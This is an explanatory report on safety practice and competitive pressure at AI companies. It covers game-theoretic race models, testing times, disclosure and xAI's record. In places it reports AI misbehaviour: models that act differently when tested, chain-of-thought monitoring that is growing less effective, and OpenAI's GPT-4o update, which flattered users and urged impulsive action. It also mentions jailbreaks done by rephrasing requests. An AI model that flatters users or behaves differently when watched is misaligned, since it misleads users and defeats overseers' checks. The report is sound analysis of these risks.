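# Speed, restraint and safety practice at AI companies, with the record of Elon Musk's firms

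## What counts as a safety practice, and which companies are at issue?

AI safety practice is the work an AI company does to find out what harm its models could cause and to make that harm less likely. Companies test a model before public release, train it to refuse dangerous requests, decide who gets access, and watch for misuse afterwards. Most of this work is voluntary, outsiders see little of it, and it takes time a company could spend getting the product out. For these reasons, people have long argued over whether firms competing to build the most capable AI will do this work properly.

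Elon Musk has called AI more "dangerous than nukes", as Nolan (2025) recalled in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Musk also controls an AI company, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Its main American rivals are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that drew on more than 100 experts, divides the making of such a model into six stages: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a product, release, and monitoring. In practice the stages overlap, and developers often repeat them.

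Safety work can begin with the data. Developers gather a huge number of examples from across the internet and filter them, and at this stage they can remove abusive material or dangerous technical knowledge so that the model never learns it. They then pre-train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to a particular use.

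Developers shape a model's behaviour during post-training. In one common method, people judge the model's answers and the developer rewards the model for producing the kind those people prefer. A known side effect is that a model trained too hard for human approval can become flattering or deceptive. Developers also teach the model to refuse certain requests at this stage, and they may expose it to attacks so that it learns to resist them.

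When a company turns the model into a product by adding a chat window, web access and other software, it can add two more safeguards, a system prompt and filters. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. In the safety framework that took effect on 30 June, xAI (2026) lists refusal training, system prompts and filters as its safeguards, with the filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Companies use several layers because each one sometimes fails. Users can still get harmful answers out of well-defended models by rephrasing a request or breaking it into harmless-looking steps.

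Before releasing a model, the company has to test it. Capability tests measure how much the model could help someone who wanted to cause harm, for example by finding weaknesses in software or guiding a beginner through laboratory work. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. They adapt their approach to the particular system, which a fixed list of questions cannot do.

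These tests can change a release without proving that a model is dangerous. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards.

A red team may find no problems because it had too little time or access, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the absence of identified risks does not mean the risks are low. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to behave differently in each. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

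The company itself then usually decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate such a decision before release. The US government has since taken a small part in the process. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, it asked developers to voluntarily give it access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before wider release, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). OpenAI later announced the general release of GPT-5.6 after the administration had asked for a limited release, Axios' *Scoop* reported.

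A company can limit a release by giving the model to a small group first, or by selling access through its own servers while keeping the model itself private. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Companies usually publish a model card (also called a system card) with each release, describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

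Monitoring starts once people are using the product. xAI mentions user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. If it finds a serious incident, it may cut off the accounts involved or temporarily shut the system down. Such measures depend on the company running the model on its own computers. A company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and those users can remove the safeguards more easily.

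A step can fairly be called a safety practice if its result could change what the company releases, who may use it, or how long it stays available. A red-teaming exercise that ends a week before launch qualifies if engineers are free to delay the launch. If nobody may move the date, the exercise is closer to paperwork, although its findings may still help with the next model. Publishing the results also counts, because it lets outsiders check the company's judgement.

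### Present harm and catastrophic risk

People already use AI to produce scams, blackmail material and sexual images of real people who never consented. These cases are well documented, but nobody has good figures on how common they are. Other harms are less certain but could be far more severe. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. People might also lose control of an AI system, meaning they could no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down.

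Present harms lead to complaints, police reports and court cases, so a company's record on them is partly visible from outside. To study catastrophes that have not occurred, researchers rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. A company that has never caused a catastrophe may have been careful, or its models may have been too weak to cause one.

The daily work differs too. In a letter to US senator Chuck Grassley, xAI described how it reports users to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. NCMEC had told the company in late 2025 that its reports lacked details that would make them more useful to law enforcement. By 10 January 2026, xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with more complete information. This safety work bears directly on present harm, but it doesn't stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, nor does a chemical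 weapons filter protect a person whose face appears in a fake nude picture.

Safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say which severe risks they test for and what they will do about them, tend to emphasise catastrophic risks. Bengio and colleagues observe that the frameworks put less emphasis on non-consensual intimate images. xAI's framework dated 31 December 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). Its current framework names four areas: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It does not list abusive imagery, although xAI may assess other risks under it.

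A company can therefore have a plan for the gravest dangers and still fail at something more ordinary. Five weeks after the date on xAI's 2025 framework, Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described the company as under mounting regulatory scrutiny because its chatbot had spread sexualised images. Conversely, a chatbot that never produced an abusive picture might still supply the missing step in a weapons project. Newer model cards cover both kinds of risk. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has separate entries for child safety, self-harm, weapons refusals and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), and a good score on one is no reason to expect a good score on another.

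The victims of a fake intimate image suffer psychological and social harm, while the company that built the tool may bear little of it. Economists call this a market failure because the company's production costs don't include all of the damage. A catastrophe would also harm people far beyond a company's customers, but its probability is so hard to estimate that even a company willing to pay for prevention would struggle to know how much spending was enough.

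### The companies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a frontier safety policy. METR is a research group that evaluates AI models. The twelve include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, so having a policy no longer sets a company apart.

xAI grew out of Musk's break with OpenAI. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI five years later as a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. In the same court case Musk told jurors that OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit because of his concern about the safety of AI, and because he did not want companies like Google alone to control it.

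In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in an all-stock deal that Fortune (2026) put at $33 billion. Musk already owned both companies. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, announced that it was buying xAI, as Tamsut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). Since then, one parent company has owned the rocket business, Grok, and the social network where many people use Grok.

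SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026, raising $75 billion in what Bloomberg's *What to Know About SpaceX’s Record-Breaking IPO* (2026) called the largest stock market debut in history. Its shares rose 19% that day, according to Axios' *SpaceX shoots 19% higher in first day of trading* (2026).

The AI business now also operates as SpaceXAI, which its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes as another name for the same legal entity, XAI LLC. Grok 4.5 was its first model after the listing, and the company trained it with Cursor, a coding start-up it had acquired. According to Axios, the company also leases computing capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google.

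Tesla, the carmaker, remains a separate company. It and SpaceX negotiated over a merger in 2026 but ended the talks on 7 December after failing to agree on a valuation or other terms, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*. Musk controls both firms. He has more than 80% of the votes in SpaceX and about a fifth in Tesla, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall*.

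Tesla sells driver assistance software that steers and brakes, but the human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. xAI's framework is for chatbots and other general-purpose models and does not govern Tesla's software. Tesla's record can therefore show how another company under Musk handles safety claims, but not whether Grok is safe.

### Promises, measurements and comparisons

Companies make three kinds of safety claim, and each needs its own evidence.

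A company's promise to publish safety information is much easier to check than its promise to test models before release. xAI says its risk evaluations are "a precondition for release of our models for public use". To check that, an outsider would want dated records showing that the tests came before the launch and used the released version, and that somebody had the power to stop the launch. Companies rarely publish such records. xAI also says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes detailed model cards for each of its frontier models, and anybody can look for the card on launch day. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Nolan looked and found none. The company said it had run internal evaluations. The missing card did not disprove this, but the public had only the company's statement as evidence.

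A measurement quantifies what a model does. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model answered 7% of requests that broke the company's rules when it reasoned at length first, and 5% when it did not. xAI wrote the requests itself, each was a single message rather than a conversation, and a separate AI model judged whether Grok had helped or refused. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks as an agent, the reasoning version complied 14% of the time, so the choice of test alone can double the figure.

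The protection a 95% refusal rate gives also depends on how many times an attacker can try. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one answer, since 1 − 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.51. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, while a well-chosen rewording may work on the first try. These figures are also for the underlying model, and the product's filters may catch some of what the model lets through.

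The best check on a measurement is for outsiders to repeat it with their own questions on the released version. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a partial check of this kind. The company gave outside evaluators an early version of the model, which they tested with a focus on catastrophic risk. Their results apply to the final version only if later training did not change the behaviour they tested.

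Comparisons between companies are the hardest safety claims to support. In a deposition for the lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk said that "nobody has committed suicide because of Grok" and that "apparently they have because of ChatGPT", as quoted in Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI’s safety record in deposition, defends xAI’s Grok* (2026). The remark drew on lawsuits still in progress, according to OECD's *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, so no court had yet settled what caused those deaths. Even a count of proven cases would need adjusting for use. If two chatbots were equally safe, and their users were equally vulnerable and used them in the same way, the one with ten times as many users would have about ten times as many cases. A sound comparison would need the number of users, the kinds of conversation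 they have, and an equally thorough search for harm on both sides. Comparing refusals would require testing both models on the same questions, because a 5% answer rate on xAI's private questions isn't comparable to a 5% rate on someone else's.

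## Why would competition make a company spend less on safety?

If an AI company spends an extra month testing a model, its rivals have an extra month to catch up. A delayed release can also lose customers to a less cautious competitor, which is why Bengio and colleagues think firms that invest heavily in safety may be at a disadvantage. Researchers have built mathematical models to work out when this pressure makes companies less careful, how strong it is, and what would relieve it. These models describe incentives and provide little evidence of how any particular company has behaved, but they help identify which facts about a company and its market matter.

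### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, with each 0.1 of added safety lowering its score by 0.1.

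The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards that rival. When e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Musk's testimony that he did not want companies like Google alone to control AI expresses some enmity in this sense, though nobody has quantified it.

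Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between the best team and the runner-up the lead, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by going just below s − Δ. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The two options are equally good when

s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

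The leader sets its safety level at Δ/e, or at 1 where Δ/e is greater than 1. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would gain by overtaking it, and if it chose a lower one, it would be running an unnecessary risk.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the runner-up can expect 0.3 whether it overtakes at safety 0.3 or holds back (0.5 × 0.6). If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the runner-up would overtake, because it could expect almost 0.6 by doing so and only 0.48 by holding back. Both teams in this example would much rather lose the race than see a disaster, yet the chance of disaster is still 50%.

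### More teams and more information

The danger also depends on how many teams are racing and what they know. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 2 and enmity 1, the formulas in their paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
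|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When more teams compete, the leader is more likely to have a close rival. The average gap between the best and second-best teams is µ/3 with two teams and µ/6 with five.

Knowing rivals' capabilities adds to the danger because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to drop its precautions. Both patterns have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and µ is high enough, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. When µ and enmity are both low, full information can be safer than partial information.

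Later work gives less support to secrecy. *Information Hazards in AI Races* says that a team that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Companies publish test scores for the models they release but may be using stronger ones internally, so their situation lies between the last two rows of the table.

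The finding about the number of firms has held up better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms moves them towards speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they would expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. An executive who reasons this way could sincerely warn about AI and still build it, though the model doesn't establish that any particular executive is sincere.

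### Prizes, liability and customers

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that whoever finishes first takes the whole prize. Real companies release one model after another, and customers can switch. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, accept in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that the race may have no finish line and that being first may be worth little. A company that enters late can use the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules it will face. If those benefits are large enough, speed loses much of its value. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci found that competition can lead firms to deploy too early to gain an advantage, or to wait too long so they can learn from other firms' experiments.

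Companies can race hard even when arriving first only improves their odds of winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this case. In its main scenario, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. When the three labs race, they put half their computing power into capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. Under a common rule chosen for the three labs' joint benefit, this would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

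The labs behave so differently in the two cases because they require different reductions in hazard to justify each further month of delay. Under the common rule, a lab waits another month if doing so lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%, which offsets the loss from waiting. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 points again offset the loss from waiting, another 0.5 arise because the lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 7.5 offset falling behind its rivals.

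These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The exercise therefore can't show that companies race this hard. It does suggest that if they do, impatience and a shared danger don't fully explain it, and the fear of losing the prize must be a large part of the reason.

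*Racing to the Precipice* also leaves out liability. In its model, a disaster harms the team that caused it no more than it harms everyone else. The paper does not include an extra penalty, L, for the responsible team, but we can add one to the model. Overtaking then becomes less attractive, and by the same reasoning as before, the leader's safety level rises to (Δ + L + ΔL)/(e + L), again with a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, a penalty worth half the prize raises the safety level from 0.2 to 0.53.

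Drug makers probably have a similar incentive to spend less on safety, since being early is also valuable in their industry. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they don't race to the bottom is that regulators, courts and customers make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products. These pressures are weaker in AI. Most AI applications need little or no regulatory approval, and buyers struggle to judge how safe a model is, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out.

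Liability also works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends compulsory insurance for frontier developers, arguing that insurers would insist on minimum precautions against catastrophe. Insurers would still have to price an event that has never happened.

Customers can create some of the missing pressure to spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers businesses that buy access to a company's model and bear the costs when it misbehaves. These businesses are willing to make the model safer with their own data or pay the provider to do so. Safety then brings in revenue, which the race model leaves out.

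This helps most where the customer is also the person at risk. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't invent account balances, but it has much less reason to pay for a filter that stops a stranger using the same model to plan a poisoning. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* assumes that the business customers bear all the safety costs, so its result does not apply to harms to outsiders, such as fake intimate images.

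### The safety tax

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all safety work slows a team down, and always at the same rate. Other researchers treat the rate as an open question. They use the term "safety tax" for the extra cost of deploying an AI system that acts in line with human values, compared with an equivalent system that does not.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the tax into a pair of equations. A company buys computing power and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

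p = B · Xₚ^β

s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing power the company uses for performance and safety. A and B measure how productive that computing power is, and α and β measure how quickly results improve as the company uses more. The tax is θ. When θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. When it is zero there is no tax, and when it is negative better performance makes safety easier. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be negative where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars.

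If α and β are both 0.5, a company that quadruples its spending on both performance and safety will double its performance. Safety also doubles if θ is 0, stays the same if θ is 1, and falls by half if θ is 2, even though the company's priorities haven't changed. When θ is 2, the company would have to spend a growing share of its computing power on safety just to keep safety from falling.

The effect of cheaper computing on the race depends on the same parameter, θ. If the companies are identical, a price cut makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β and less likely when it is smaller. Jensen and colleagues reached their results by solving the model for many chosen values, so they call these results robust observations, not proofs.

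Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier models, and it probably differs between safety practices. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful and can also make it less harmful. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which helpful and harmless language models improved in similar ways as they grew. But testing before release takes up calendar time, and a filter on biology questions will sometimes block a legitimate researcher. A company under pressure therefore has good commercial reasons to keep the safety work that makes its models more useful while cutting the work that takes up time or blocks legitimate users.

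### When safer technology leads to more risk

Companies may offset some of the benefit of a lower safety tax by taking bigger risks with the safer technology, which is called risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, studies this effect in a race between two states to deploy a military technology. Each state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

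In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster below about 17% each time, both states always deploy it. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back. Above 20%, the leader can also wait, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker version. A safety advance that lowers the risk from just above 17% to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely over the whole race, because the state that had been holding back now deploys the most powerful version too. Once the risk is low enough that both would deploy it anyway, further advances reduce the danger.

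Gan found a milder effect. When every lab in the model must raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs also put more into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies, including xAI, signed in September 2026. The accord provides for audits of safety controls but sets no limit on speed. In the model, such an agreement could lower risk but would not slow the race.

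The two results differ because labs were holding back in only one of them. Gan's labs were already racing, so safety work still helped, though less than it might have. In the draft by Stafford and colleagues, safety work does harm when it removes the reason for waiting. An AI company that withholds a model until it has built a better filter is in the situation that draft describes. The filter makes each use less dangerous, but it also allows millions of people to start using the model. Whether the public ends up safer depends on how well the filter works compared with how dangerous the model is without it.

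In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader who is far enough ahead can take every precaution. But in Stafford and colleagues' model, a large lead can also be dangerous, because the competitor who is behind may gamble on safety. It does so if it strongly dislikes the prospect of losing and is capable enough to have a real chance, and the danger then falls if it catches up. A competitor with almost no chance gives up, which also reduces the danger.

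*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural support. Whether people playing a simplified race chose unsafe development depended partly on their position and partly on what their rivals had done. They chose it less often when the risk to themselves was high, though some still did. These findings come from exploratory analyses, and the players were not running companies, but the results are a reason to watch latecomers such as xAI.

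### The race to the top

Some people expect competition to have the opposite effect, usually called a "race to the top". They think a careful company at the front of the field raises the standard that customers, employees and governments expect, so its rivals have to meet it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues provide some of the best formal support for this idea. In their model, if one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. If the firm could quietly drop its promise as soon as a rival got close, the rival would have no reason to slow down.

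Askell and colleagues set out more generally when a company will be careful. Let p be the probability that its rival is careful. The company does best by being careful if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Suppose a company's payoff is a = 3 if it and its rival are both careful, b = 0 if only the company is careful, c = 4 if only the company is careless, and d = 1 if both are careless. The company then does better by being careless, whatever the probability p that its rival is careful. If customers or regulators punish a company that cuts corners while its rival does not, so that c drops from 4 to 2, being careful becomes the better choice once p is above one half.

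A good example achieves nothing in the first case, but it can be decisive in the second, because each visibly careful company makes the next more confident that others will be careful too. Trust can also break down in the same way. Openness about safety work matters a good deal here, since a rival can't respond to precautions it doesn't know about.

How rivals respond also depends on the number of labs. When one lab slows down, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. But if there are several of them, each extra month of speed may also improve their chances by more than it did before. Gan works out which effect is stronger for small changes. With N labs, the others slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps even if it loses. For two labs any prize is large enough, for three it must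 be more than three times that value, and for four more than eight times. Below those levels, one lab's restraint makes the others speed up. Even when the others do slow down, they do so by less than the first lab, so its restraint achieves much less than the same rule applied to every lab.

Whether firms race also depends on how dangerous they think racing is. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can race, pause or let safety research keep up with them. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low, restraint is the only one when the risk is high, and either can happen in between. Suppose that racing would make both firms' profits grow by 20% a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as the firms can. Their formula implies that racing forever leaves both firms worse off than matching the pace of safety research if the yearly risk of disaster is above about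 10%. Firms that think the risk is 1% would race, and a careful competitor's example would not change their minds.

A company that is only slightly more careful than its rivals may not make the race any safer. Jensen and colleagues found that giving such a company cheaper computing often makes the whole race more dangerous, because its rivals spend less on safety to keep up. If the advantage is so large that the others can no longer compete, the favoured company can focus on safety and the danger falls. This is a problem for anyone who joins the race to be its most responsible member, since a new company usually starts as one more close competitor.

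Other industries have tried to raise their own standards, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another, with Responsible Care, a programme run by the chemical industry. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One likely reason is that a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties.

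Both theories can be right about the same company. Competition should push standards up where buyers can see whether a product is reliable and suffer when it isn't. It should push them down where precautions are slow or expensive, outsiders bear the harm, and several companies are closely matched and cannot check on each other.

The spread of published safety policies fits a race to the top, but a policy takes little effort to write, and a company can publish one without changing any release. Stronger evidence would be rivals copying a delay or a restriction that was losing the first company sales. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence about whether these work in the long run.

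## Has speed cut into safety work at the leading companies?

If competition is cutting into safety work, testing before release should be cut early, because it delays the release and brings in no customers. Companies under pressure might also publish less about their tests, or give safety researchers fewer staff and less computing power. Outsiders know something about testing times and published documents, but very little about staff and spending.

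### Time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months of testing, while o3, a newer model, had only days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some testers had less than a week, and one called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the work, who also said testing had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

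A short test can miss worrying abilities. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that some of GPT-4's came to light only after two months of testing. Testers would have to work almost nine times as fast to get as far in a week.

The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and testers nearly always want more time. The two figures also may not measure quite the same thing, since an outside tester can have a few days with a model that the company's own staff have studied for longer. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said in that document it might release a model carrying "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

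Some of the clearest evidence on testing time in 2026 comes from METR's work on Anthropic's models. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. It estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55 hours. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days.

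METR had access to Anthropic's model for ten business days, which is longer than some of OpenAI's testers reportedly had in 2025, though this one case is weak evidence about the industry. METR ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. An evaluator can learn more from such material than from two weeks of questioning a model, but has to trust the company's figures.

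In June, METR had run out of hard enough tasks, a problem that extra days of testing would not have solved. Evaluators need time between releases to build new tasks, and METR published its summaries for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 12 weeks apart. A six-month test that began in June would have continued well after the next model arrived. Frequent releases can therefore weaken testing even if no company shortens the test of any single model.

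Each day of testing may also give less assurance than it used to. Developers often check a model for misbehaviour by reading its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out while working. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that this method was becoming less effective.

### The GPT-4o update

A release can also go wrong because a company has no test for a problem or overrules the people who notice it. Both happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users. OpenAI explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good judgement.

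At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. In each update, it trained the model to produce answers that scored well on several "reward signals", such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each seemingly beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

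Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's internal expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the release process included no specific test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Managers therefore had to weigh good test results against a few testers' negative impressions. They launched because users in the trial had responded well, and OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call".

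The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat deception, hallucination (stating false things as fact), unreliability and problems with a model's personality, among other issues, as grounds for blocking a launch. This would apply even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and user ratings were good. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

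OpenAI mentions no deadline or rival in its account, though a company explaining its own mistake has little reason to volunteer either. More time might not have helped. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so a longer trial could have made the update look even better. Competition may have contributed indirectly, since a company that wants to keep its users has a reason to train its model on what they enjoy.

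### What the companies disclosed

In July 2023 several leading AI companies promised at the White House to publish a report for every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art, as Nolan recalled. Google and OpenAI have both since released models without such a report, known as a model card, at launch. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it labelled experimental, on 25 March 2025 and published the card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a card, and said it didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.

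The 2023 promise did not rule out either decision, because a company can call a release experimental while the public is already using it and can decide for itself whether a new model advances the state of the art. The GPT-4o update also fell outside OpenAI's usual reporting, since the company describes its safety tests in system cards only for "big new launches". OpenAI admitted that it had said too little about the update in its release notes. An update that changes how a model responds to hundreds of millions of people can do more harm than the launch of a more capable model that few people use.

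Some safety documents have since become very long. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in the report an eleven-month gap in its content filters that it had earlier missed. The discovery led Anthropic to revise its assessment of risks from known chemical and biological weapons. The gap reveals a serious lapse in monitoring, but the disclosure counts in favour of Anthropic's openness, because a company that published less could have kept quiet about it.

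Competition limits what Anthropic discloses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material was confidential and could help its rivals develop AI faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the evidence for them.

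This is a company's own statement that its rivals affect what it makes public, whereas the accounts of OpenAI's testing were anonymous. The redactions' effect on safety is less clear. If the redacted material would help other companies develop AI faster, keeping it secret could slow the race but also make Anthropic harder to hold to account.

### Staff, money and computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, which would work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that its allocation had never come close to 20%.

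Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share of its computing power going to safety would have fallen as the company grew, because the 20% referred to what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the total had then grown tenfold, the same amount would have been only 2% of it. A company can therefore maintain or even increase the resources it gives to safety while putting far more into making its models more capable.

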